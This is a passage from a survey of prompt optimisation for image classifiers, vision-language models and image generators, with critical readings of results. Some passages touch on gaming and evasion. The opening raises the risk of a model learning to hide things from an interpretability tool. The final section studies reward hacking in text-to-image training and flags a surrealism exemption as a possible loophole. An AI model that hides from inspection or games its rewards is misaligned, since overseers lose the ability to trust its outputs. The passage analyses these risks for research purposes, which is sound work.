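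The reader also proposed studying what the prompt fails to capture. Researchers would give the same inputs to a model trained with reinforcement learning and to the original model with its optimised prompt, then subtract the average internal activity of one from that of the other. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Cardoso and colleagues used to separate patterns of activity, could then show which recognisable patterns account for the difference. If a pattern related to flattery were much stronger in the trained model, the prompt would probably be missing part of the flattery strategy.

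A more elaborate version would first train a small set of added weights to reproduce the remaining difference in behaviour, then analyse those weights. Some differences in internal activity may not affect the model's responses, and this would focus the analysis on those that do.

The reader also suggested repeating the process. Someone would use the analysis to identify something the prompt lacks and add it, and GEPA would continue from the revised prompt. A wrong guess should be fairly easy to detect, because adding it wouldn't bring the prompted model's behaviour closer to the trained model's. Another advantage, in the reader's view, is that the model would not learn to hide things from the tool that inspects its internal activity. Training the model's weights to satisfy the tool could teach it to do so, but here the tool's findings would be used only to improve the prompt.

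## Optimising prompts for models that interpret images

A prompt's effect can be hard to predict from its wording, even when the prompt has only one function. CLIP, the image classifier for which Akinwande and colleagues calculated error bounds, is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It can't follow instructions, so a prompt affects it only by changing the vector that represents a class.

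### Classifying an image by its closest text

CLIP's two networks turn an image $x$ into a vector $f$ and the prompt for class $i$ into a vector $w_i$. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, write the probability of class $i$ as

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(w_i, f)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(w_j, f)/\tau}}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that CLIP learned in training. If $\tau$ is 0.01, tiny differences in cosine decide the answer.

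Suppose CLIP computes a cosine similarity of 0.27 between a photo of a small dog and the prompt "a photo of a dog", and 0.26 between the same photo and "a photo of a cat". Dividing the difference by $\tau = 0.01$ gives 1, so the probability of "dog" is $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. If an engineer adds the word "fluffy" to both prompts and the similarities become 0.28 for the dog prompt and 0.30 for the cat prompt, CLIP chooses "cat" with a probability of 88%.

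Real prompts can be just as sensitive. On Caltech101, a set of photos of common objects, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points.

### Learning vectors instead of words

Zhou and colleagues' method, CoOp (Context Optimization), avoids choosing words by learning a soft prompt. Each class prompt has the form

$$[v_1][v_2]\dots[v_{M}][\text{class name}]$$

CoOp keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors $v$ to raise the log-likelihood of the right class on a few labelled images. Normally all classes share the same 16 vectors, so their prompts differ only in the class name.

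With 16 images per class, CoOp beat handwritten prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, but only 4.8 on ImageNet.

To find out what the vectors meant, Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each one. For photos of pets, the first six were "tosc", "judge", "fluffy", "cart", "harlan" and "paw". Two of these relate to pets, but the sequence makes no sense. When training started from the vectors for "a photo of a", the nearest words were mostly unchanged afterwards. Average accuracy was 72.65% whether training started from that phrase or from random numbers. Soft prompts can therefore work equally well whether their nearest words are gibberish or an ordinary phrase, much as Khashabi and colleagues found with language models. Kongsomjit and colleagues cite evidence from language models that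 soft prompts lie in different regions of the vector space from ordinary text, which may be why the nearest words are unhelpful.

The learned vectors also depend on the classes in the training images. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CoOp's vectors generalise poorly to other classes from the same dataset. The vectors work better on new pictures of the same classes. With four vectors, CoOp beat handwritten prompts on all four altered versions of ImageNet that Zhou and colleagues tried, but with 16 it did slightly worse than they did on sketches and artistic images.

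### A language model writes the template

*IPO* (Du, Sun and Snoek, 2024) searches for a natural-language prompt template. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the 20 best templates so far with their scores and proposes five more. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo can't process images, a second model describes the training images for it. The search returns the template with the highest accuracy.

The next table shows average accuracy on 11 datasets, for classes the search used and classes it didn't. CoPrompt learns vectors, as CoOp does, but adds them to both of CLIP's networks.

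| Method | Seen classes, 1 image each | Unseen classes | Seen classes, 16 images each | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 69.3% | 74.2% | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 72.1% | 66.7% | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoPrompt | 70.4% | 70.1% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| IPO | 71.8% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 80.5% |

With more training images, CoOp did much better on the seen classes but worse on the unseen ones. IPO was the best method on unseen classes in both settings, so restricting the search to words seems to limit overfitting. However, this restriction lowers the score on seen classes by a few points when there are enough images to train good vectors.

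It is less clear how much the image descriptions contributed. Du and colleagues report that the descriptions added 1.0 point on unseen classes, but another table gives exactly the same figures for a different comparison, so one of the tables is probably mistaken. The searches with 16 images per class left the descriptions out because they didn't fit into GPT-3.5 Turbo's input.

### Readable prompts with misleading words

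IPO's prompts are readable, but several give little indication of why they work, even though Du and colleagues call them interpretable. The prompt for EuroSAT begins "Analyze the [class] vehicles in the satellite image with state-of-the-art algorithms", but EuroSAT's classes are types of land, such as annual crop land, not vehicles, and CLIP cannot choose which algorithms to use. The prompt still raised accuracy from 56.5% to 65.0% on seen classes and from 64.1% to 82.1% on unseen ones.

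Deleting words gives a better idea of what matters. These are some of the results for photos of flowers:

| Prompt | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the unique visual features of the [class] flower accurately. | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| Without "accurately" | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| Without "Identify" | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Without "flower" | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| Class name only | 61.8% | 75.8% |

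On seen classes, the word "flower" matters far more than the instruction to identify unique features. An engineer would probably have included the word anyway, as Zhou and colleagues' handwritten prompt for the same dataset already ended with "a type of flower". In IPO's main results, handwritten prompts scored 72.1% and 77.8% on the two groups of flower classes, so the search gained only about two points on each.

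### Descriptions of each class

A template adds the same words to every class. A language model can also write a description of each class to help tell similar ones apart, but Qu, Gou and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProAPO* that these descriptions often don't help. The descriptions of the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross both mentioned a "hooked bill" and "webbed feet", and the description of the jackfruit mentioned a "strong smell", which an image can't show.

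ProAPO has a language model write a library of templates and descriptions, then searches for the best combination by adding, removing, replacing and merging them. It optimises the template first, then the descriptions. In an example with two albatross species, it dropped descriptions of features they share and kept the Laysan albatross's white body.

ProAPO's search uses one labelled image per class, so many candidate prompts tie for the best training accuracy. It therefore also rewards candidates for giving the correct class a high score, which serves the same purpose as the log-likelihood of the right answer in a text task. Its prompts averaged 64.6% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 59.6% for CoOp with the same number of images. With another version of CLIP, ProAPO reached 65.0% on 13 datasets, while descriptions from the same library without a search reached 62.3%.

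Prompts in words also transfer between models much better than learned vectors do. Qu and colleagues optimised prompts for ImageNet on one version of CLIP and used them on three others. CoOp's accuracy fell to between 20.6% and 39.5%, compared with 60.6% to 66.6% for a handwritten prompt and 62.1% to 69.9% for ProAPO's prompts. Another version of CLIP gives words different vectors, but the words keep roughly the same meaning, whereas CoOp's vectors fit only the network that produced them.

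### Testing the descriptions without the class name

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that adding random words and characters to class names worked about as well for CLIP as adding descriptions written by GPT-3. This casts doubt on whether a prompt that lists the features of an albatross explains how CLIP recognises one. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the random additions averaged 60.9%, slightly more than the 60.0% for one well-known set of descriptions.

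Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tried the opposite, keeping the descriptions and removing the class names. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the descriptions carry some information, but most of the accuracy depends on the class name. Adding the descriptions to the bare class name raised accuracy by 4.2 points. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' result with the same image network, the phrase "a photo of a" adds almost three points by itself.

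A language model asked to describe a class describes its typical member without looking at any images. Its description of strawberries includes "red", which is true but counts against every strawberry in a set of black-and-white sketches. Gare and colleagues instead compare a large pool of attributes with real images of each class and keep the ones that fit best. For the sketched strawberries, these include "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

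Without class names, five attributes per class reached 19.4% accuracy on ImageNet when they came from the same pool as the language model's descriptions, and 23.8% when they came from a larger pool. Using every attribute in the larger pool for each class, with a weight for each attribute, raised accuracy to 45.5%. This version is the most accurate but the least useful as an explanation, because the attribute lists for the 1,000 classes are too long to read.

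In practice people would keep the class names. Prompts combining names with selected attributes reached 60.1% with one image per class, compared with 57.2% for CoOp. CoOp caught up at eight images per class and led by 1.6 points at 16. More data soon stops helping a method that can only choose among fixed words, while vectors can keep improving.

### Explaining a soft prompt afterwards

Someone who wants CoOp's accuracy can also train the soft prompt as usual and then try to describe the result in words. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) do this in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* with a method called PromptSpLiCE. CLIP's text network produces a vector for each whole class prompt, which CLIP compares with the image. PromptSpLiCE expresses that vector as a mixture of words, instead of looking up the nearest word to each learned vector.

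The dictionary contains 10,000 common words from image captions. PromptSpLiCE subtracts the average word vector from everything, because CLIP's text vectors all have a large part in common, and rescales the results to the same length. It then looks for non-negative weights $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert C a - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

Here $z$ is the class vector and $C$ contains the word vectors. The first term is small if the mixture is close to $z$, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. Kamiya and colleagues fit the mixture before and after training so they can compare the two lists of words.

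On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For annual crop land in EuroSAT, "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". For a Fiat 500 convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up. Datasets with larger changes also tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. However, the correlation is based on only 11 points, and EuroSAT, which had by far the largest gain, may account for much of it.

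Many words have similar vectors, so the calculation can swap one for another without changing the mixture much. The odd words therefore don't show that CLIP has started to associate farmland with baseball. Training two soft prompts from different random seeds would help measure this effect. If their lists differed as much as the lists before and after training, the figure of 1.6 would mean little. Kamiya and colleagues also didn't test whether the words matter by removing "baseman" from the class vector and measuring accuracy again.

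The top ten words are also a small part of the mixture, which needs about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the real vector. Even that match may not be close enough. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so their cosines with an image can differ by up to 0.2. In the dog and cat example, a difference of 0.02 decided the answer. In Patel and colleagues' terms, the ten words are scrutable but may not be faithful. Using the full mixture improves faithfulness, but so many words are hardly scrutable.

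### Putting a reference image in the prompt

Newer vision-language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, answer questions about images and follow written instructions, so critique-based prompt searches work on them too. *UniAPO* (2025) extends this approach to image and video tasks and stores earlier feedback and prompts to make the search more stable.

These models can also take several images at once, so the prompt can contain a picture. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Optimization*, search for a text and a reference image together. The objective is still the average score, but each candidate is now a pair. Their method, MPO, repeats four steps:

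1. GPT-4o mini receives the current pair and some questions that the task model got wrong, and writes one critique that covers both the text and the image.
2. It rewrites the text and describes the image that should go with it.
3. An image generator follows this description. It makes a new image, edits the current one, or combines the images from several earlier prompts.
4. MPO tests nine new pairs and keeps the best three.

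Using one critique for both the text and the image is meant to stop them from contradicting each other. The gain was smaller when Choi and colleagues replaced the image with one that MPO had optimised alongside a different text. A picture taken from the task's own questions helped much less.

Testing every pair thoroughly would be expensive, so MPO assumes that a new prompt will be about as good as its parent. It describes its belief about each prompt's accuracy with a Beta distribution, which has two counts: $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures. For a parent with an estimated accuracy of $\hat{\mu}$, the new prompt starts with

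$$\alpha = 10\hat{\mu} + 1, \qquad \beta = 10(1 - \hat{\mu}) + 1$$

If the parent's accuracy is 70%, MPO starts the new prompt's counts of right and wrong answers at 8 and 4, as though it had already answered ten questions and got seven right, with one added to each count. Five right and five wrong answers would change the counts to 13 and 9, an estimated accuracy of 59%. Without the parent's record, the estimate would be 50%. MPO tests each further batch of questions on the prompt whose accuracy could plausibly be highest. Using the parent's record is reasonable because the scores of parents and their offspring had a correlation of 0.88. It reduced the number of test runs needed to reach the same accuracy by 42%.

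### Where the reference image helps

The table compares MPO with PE2, which optimises only text, on the five image tasks. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was the task model.

| Task | Handwritten | PE2 | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant diseases | 42.2% | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Bird species | 47.9% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Medical scans | 35.2% | 35.8% | 38.2% |
| Driving scenes | 49.7% | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| Satellite images | 51.0% | 55.2% | 55.9% |

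MPO gained much more on the first two tasks, where the same few classes recur and one picture can show what distinguishes them. The other three tasks involve varied questions about varied scenes, so a single reference image helps less. Across all ten tasks in the study, which also included videos and molecules, MPO averaged 65.1% and APO, the best text-only method, averaged 60.0%.

On plant diseases, MPO's text scored 55.6% without its reference image, 20.8 points lower than with it. This gap overstates the image's contribution because the text was written to accompany it. Some of the optimised texts even include an instruction to consult the reference image, which makes no sense without one. A fairer comparison is with the best search that used no reference image, SEE, which reached 69.0%. By that measure, the image adds about seven points. The drop also means that MPO's prompts should not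 be judged by their text alone.

The quality of the image generator mattered somewhat. The score on plant diseases was 71.8% with a small open generator and 76.4% with GPT-Image. The task model also has to process the reference image with every question, which increases the compute needed for each answer.

### Showing the failures to the optimiser model

In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use images during the search but produce an ordinary text prompt. They argue that optimiser models usually receive the question, the wrong answer and the right answer but not the image, so they can't tell whether the task model overlooked a small label or misread a scan. Their method, Cross-Modal Visual Feedback (CMVF), diagnoses failures in two stages.

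In the first step, the optimiser model receives each image that the task model got wrong, along with its question, and describes the relevant details. It doesn't receive the task model's answer or the correct one yet, because it might invent visual evidence to fit them. In the second step, it receives up to 30 of these descriptions with the answers, looks for details that the task model repeatedly misses, and rewrites the prompt to mention them.

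The next table gives average accuracy on eight sets of questions about medical images, charts, photos and text in photos. The middle column is the best of five searches without images.

| Task model | Best without images | CMVF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 55.6% | 58.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 53.8% | 55.9% |

The largest gain was 6.5 points, on questions about everyday scenes with Qwen3.5-4B, though CMVF's score there had a standard deviation of 3.8 over three runs. A CMVF search took 2.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for TextGrad, and the final prompts averaged about 205 tokens, slightly longer than TextGrad's. Answering a question requires no additional model calls or images.

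Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the images, but their tests suggest that the images explain only part of them. On Qwen3.5-4B, TextGrad averaged 70.3%. Adding feedback of the same length as CMVF's, but without access to the images, gave 71.9%. Descriptions of the failed images raised this to 72.8%, and looking for patterns across them raised it to 75.0%. The images alone therefore added about one point, while summarising many failures together added about two. The study has no clear test of the same summary without images.

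The equivalent gain for LLaVA is larger, but it starts from an unusually weak baseline. On everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 69.1% without images to 81.3% with the full method. APO scored 81.6% on the same questions without using images.

CMVF's prompts read like sensible advice. For charts, the prompt tells the model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. For questions about text in photos, it tells the model to look for small text and check details, and accuracy with this prompt was 71.5%. TextGrad's prompt for the same task scored 63.8%. It told the model to ignore any text, labels or metadata it couldn't verify by looking, which a person who knew the task would have immediately recognised as a problem.

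OPRO's prompt asks the model to imagine its mind as "a vast, still pond". A person would probably have rejected this prompt too, since imagining a pond has no obvious connection to reading street signs, but it scored 69.1%. People can spot bad advice by reading a prompt, but they can't reliably rank prompts that way.

The advice in CMVF's prompts is general enough to work on other models. The prompts CMVF optimised for the three other models scored 71.5% to 73.1% on Qwen3.5-4B, higher than the prompt TextGrad optimised for Qwen3.5-4B but lower than the 75.0% CMVF reached when it searched on that model directly.

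### What words and pictures leave out

CMVF can pass on only what the optimiser model can put into words. It can direct the task model to a bird's beak, but the exact curve of the beak or shade of the feathers is easier to show than to describe. This may be why searching over text levelled off sooner on the bird species. After the third round, APO gained only 1.1 more points, while MPO gained 6.4. Liu and colleagues didn't include MPO in their comparison, so it isn't known how much a better-informed text search could narrow its lead on such tasks.

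Words or pictures in a prompt do not necessarily fix a weakness in how the model processes images. Gare and colleagues collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines, which CLIP tended to confuse with lemons. CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary pictures and 51.3% on these. Including selected attributes in the prompts raised accuracy to 85.6% and 55.1%, but did not narrow the gap. Some of the pictures were drawings, so colour may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

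Readers also can't tell from a reference image how it affects the task model. One of MPO's searches produced a picture to help tell four species of grosbeak apart, but the picture doesn't show whether the model uses the colour of the feathers, the shape of the beak, the background or the order of the birds. A sentence about the beak would at least suggest what to test. If the generator has drawn a bird with the wrong markings, an ornithologist may notice the error without knowing whether it affects any answers.

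The tests in the MPO study replaced or removed the whole image, so they show that the image matters but not which part of it. An engineer could test individual parts by changing one thing at a time, such as recolouring a wing or blanking out the background, and rerunning the validation questions after each change. Du and colleagues made the same check when they deleted "flower" from a prompt. The check is more necessary for images, which aren't already divided into words.

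## Optimising prompts for image generators

Most image generators, including Stable Diffusion, make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Prompt searches on these models have two separate goals: prompt recovery looks for text that would reproduce a given picture, and prompt rewriting looks for a version of a user's request that produces a better picture. The generator is the task model in both.

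### Recovering a prompt from a picture

*PromptEvolver* (2026) lists several uses for recovered prompts, including making variations of a reference picture and finding which descriptions best explain a generator's output.

Generating a picture for every candidate prompt would be slow. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by using CLIP to compare the text with the picture directly. If $f(p)$ is CLIP's vector for the prompt and $g(x)$ its vector for the target picture, their search minimises

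$$L(p) = 1 - \cos(f(p), g(x))$$

The chosen version of CLIP has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2, so a prompt that scores as a good match for the picture under CLIP has a good chance of steering the generator towards that picture.

Their method, PEZ, works as follows:

1. It starts with the vectors of a few random tokens, usually eight. These are the continuous copy of the prompt.
2. It projects the copy onto real tokens, by finding the nearest token to each vector.
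3. It computes the loss for those tokens, and the gradient at that point.
4. It uses this gradient to move the continuous copy a small step, and leaves the copy unprojected.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 about 3,000 times, then projects once more and returns the tokens.

PEZ keeps an unprojected copy of the prompt in which small gradient steps add up, whereas FluentPrompt loses them when it projects back to the nearest token. For example, if "tree" is at 0 on a line, "forest" is at 1, and each gradient step moves 0.1 towards "forest", FluentPrompt returns to 0 after every step. PEZ's copy reaches 0.6 after six steps, and the nearest token becomes "forest".

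### How well PEZ's prompts work

Wen and colleagues recovered prompts for 100 pictures from each of four collections and generated new pictures from those prompts. They measured how similar the new pictures were to the originals using a larger CLIP model that the search hadn't used. The table includes CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool that captions a picture and adds phrases from a large bank of artists' names and prompt fragments.

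| Method | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photos | Celebrity portraits | AI art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| CLIP Interrogator | About 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |

PEZ performed almost as well as the tool that writes full-length prompts, with about a tenth of the tokens, but its lead over FluentPrompt was small. Soft prompts did badly even though CLIP and the generator share a text encoder. Longer PEZ prompts always had a better CLIP match to the target, but the generated images stopped improving at around 16 tokens, so the longer prompts had overfitted to CLIP.

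The prompts are only partly readable, although Wen and colleagues describe them as readable. A prompt for a night scene contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main subjects, and another used an emoji for the trees in its picture. A prompt that captured an artist's style included "illustration" and "watercolor", but also "resonvillains" and "internationalwomensday". A reader can often guess the subject but not what each token contributes, which is consistent with the low clarity ratings that PEZ's prompts received in the PIN study.

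The scores in the table don't show whether the prompts transfer to generators with a different text network. Wen and colleagues did test transfer between language models, using prompts for classifying film reviews. Prompts that reached 88% on GPT-2 Large reached 72% on the larger OPT 6.7B, where FluentPrompt's prompts reached 62% and using no prompt gave 59%. They report that a fluency penalty improved transfer, but on this task the improvement was at most 2.2 points, within the margin of error.

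Later methods aim for ordinary language from the start. *EDITOR* (2025) begins with a caption, refines its vectors and converts them back into text. *PromptEvolver* uses a vision-language model, which is shown the target picture, to combine and alter whole prompts. But even a perfect description leaves out the random noise that the generator started from. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a prompt alone can't reliably reproduce a picture, so it recovers the noise as well.

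*EDITOR* suggests using recovered prompts to trace a picture's origin. But very different prompts can have similar effects, as Melamed and colleagues' evil twins do, so a recovered prompt is evidence that some text produces a similar picture, not that anyone typed that text to make the original.

### Rewriting a request for a better picture

Prompt rewriting needs an objective with at least two parts, because the prettiest picture may not be the one the user asked for. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a rewriter called Promptist. They first trained a small version of GPT-2 to imitate 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI art, and then used reinforcement learning. For a request $x$ and a rewrite $y$ that produce the pictures $i_x$ and $i_y$, the reward is

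$$R = \underbrace{a(i_y) - a(i_x)}_{\text{gain in looks}} + \underbrace{\min(20\,c(x, i_y) - 5.6,\; 0)}_{\text{faithfulness}} - \eta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $a$ is an aesthetic score from a network trained on people's ratings of photographs, and $c$ is the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the *original* request. The faithfulness term is zero if $c$ is at least 0.28 and negative below that. The last term keeps the rewriter $\pi$ close to its state before reinforcement learning, $\pi_0$.

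On requests from real users, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, while the similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. If a single picture changed by these amounts, the reward would gain 0.79 for looks and lose 0.40 for faithfulness, so training would favour the rewrite.

Three annotators generally preferred the pictures made from Promptist's prompts to those made from the original requests. They judged how pleasing the pictures were, so their preferences are weak evidence about faithfulness.

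### How a wet roof became a painting

Given the request "The roof is wet from the rain", Promptist kept every word and added "intricate", "elegant", "digital painting", "artstation" (a website where artists show their work), "concept art" and several similar terms. If the request came from a roofer who wanted a realistic photo for a leaflet, the new picture would probably score higher for looks, and CLIP would still match it to a wet roof, but the roofer couldn't use it.

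The rewrite clearly asks for a painting, but the reason is less clear. Hao and colleagues trace a general bias towards artwork to the Lexica prompts, most of which name at least one artist. The KL term may help preserve this bias, because $\pi_0$ learned from the same prompts. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a similar term to keep rewrites understandable to people, but this doesn't exclude understandable phrases such as "digital painting".

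Such habits can do more damage if developers train the generator on the rewrites. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports an experiment with a critic whose rewrites favoured sunsets. When some of this habit carried over into training, 95.4% of the generator's pictures had sunsets. Random mistakes did much less harm. Replacing up to half of the critiques with ones meant for other prompts lowered the alignment score only from 30.9 to 28.4, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out.

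### Checking objects and relations

CLIP's similarity score can stay high when a picture has the right objects in the wrong arrangement. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore list the objects in a request and the relations between them, such as a person *with* an umbrella, and use vision models to check the picture for each. The table gives results for 2,000 photo captions, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. StruPO is their prompt rewriter.

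| Rewriter | Change in aesthetic score | Objects found | Relations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of style words added to every request | +0.68 | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| BeautifulPrompt | +0.69 | 81.9% | 35.3% |
| Promptist | +0.80 | 90.1% | 64.6% |
| VisualPrompter | −0.36 | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| StruPO | +1.02 | 91.3% | 66.6% |

BeautifulPrompt, a trained prompt rewriter, improved the look of images no more than the fixed list did, but it lost nearly half of the relations that the fixed list preserved. An engineer who measured only the aesthetic score would consider the two methods equally good.

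StruPO can only delete, reorder and insert words. Its reward combines the object and relation checks with an aesthetic score and CLIP similarity, averaged over three pictures per rewrite to reduce the effect of a single lucky picture. On requests from Lexica, removing the object and relation checks from the reward lowered the share of relations found from 69.6% to 61.1%, while the aesthetic gain rose slightly. Allowing free rewriting with the reward unchanged lowered it to 58.4%. Limiting the edits therefore mattered at least as much as rewarding faithfulness.

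Fifteen annotators compared pictures for the Lexica requests. They found StruPO's more faithful than Promptist's in 36% of cases and less faithful in 27%, with the rest tied. StruPO's lead was 6 points for requests with one relation and 16 for those with three or more. For the photo captions, they found VisualPrompter's pictures slightly more faithful than StruPO's but much less attractive. They didn't compare StruPO's pictures with ones made from the original requests, so it isn't known whether people would find StruPO's as faithful.

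StruPO's edits are easy to trace, but the rewritten prompts can be hard to read. It turned a request for a person waiting by a building into "a waiting by the building person with an umbrella", followed by a list of styles and artists. Another rewrite contained the non-word "wooarea" and three requests for natural light, one of them misspelt. The reward does not penalise bad grammar as long as the picture comes out well.

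### Other ways to protect the request

*PromptEnhancer* (Tencent, 2025) rewards a prompt rewriter for faithfulness alone, using a model that checks 24 criteria such as counting, negation and text layout. With Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1, accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points. Counting improved by 15 points, while text layout and interactions without contact each got worse by less than a point. The test used the same 24 criteria as the reward, so it could have missed changes in other aspects of the images.

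*PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one vision-language model both to rewrite requests and to score the pictures for faithfulness, looks and general appeal. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had also taken this approach. PRISM adds a penalty for the weakest score. Suppose one picture scores 0.5 for faithfulness and 1 on the other two, and a second scores 0.75 on all three. With PRISM's weights of 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.25 for each of the others, both have a weighted average of 0.75, but PRISM's reward is 0.75 for the balanced picture and at most 0.59 for the other. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, PRISM's rewrites raised the aesthetic score from 6.11 to 6.31 and CLIP similarity from 0.282 to 0.291, so by these measures the pictures looked better without becoming less faithful.

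*Maestro* (2025) reports that rewriters built on capable language models may also treat a fantastical request as illogical and rewrite it to make sense. Maestro therefore ends each round by comparing the new prompt with the original request and restoring any missing core ideas.

Users could catch many of these changes themselves if they saw the rewrite. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. They did better with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, but having GPT-4 rewrite their prompts removed 58% of this advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 wasn't told that they wanted a particular picture, and they couldn't see or correct what it had added.

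### Optimising the question that detects faults

Prompt search can also improve the score itself. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers train a generator's weights on common rewards. Training on HPS, which predicts human preferences, led to garish colours, and training on an object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. With every reward tested, the pictures contained artefacts such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

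The rewards failed to penalise these faults. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artefacts. HPS was higher for the clean picture in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. An aesthetic score based on CLIP, like the one Promptist maximises, was higher for the clean picture in only 42%.

To detect artefacts, they put a question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and turned its answer into a score:

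$$s = \frac{P(\text{no})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The question was originally just whether the picture contained any unrealistic artefacts. They used Pryzant and colleagues' APO to optimise the wording on about 200 labelled pictures, maximising the log-likelihood of the right answer. The resulting question mentions "irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors" and other anomalies, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surrealism.

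With this question, the model preferred the clean picture in 80% of pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing reward. But Hong and colleagues don't report a figure for the original question, so the effect of the new wording is unknown. They also don't mention a separate test set, so the search may have used some of the 202 pairs.

Using the detector as an additional reward in training provides better evidence. The next table shows GPT-4o's scores for pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open generator.

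| Training reward | Realism without detector | Realism with detector | Aesthetics without detector | Aesthetics with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic than before training. Adding the artefact detector made them more realistic than they were before training, but removed most of the gain in attractiveness. The training did not use GPT-4o, which makes the result more convincing, although human ratings would also help.

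The optimised question is short enough for anyone to check. For example, a reader might notice that it doesn't mention limbs, except perhaps under "anomalies", and could add them and test the new version on the same pairs. The exemption for surrealism is a possible loophole, since a generator might learn to make its mistakes look intentional. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines several safeguards in training, including a penalty for things the user didn't ask for and another for reward hacking that the developers have already observed.
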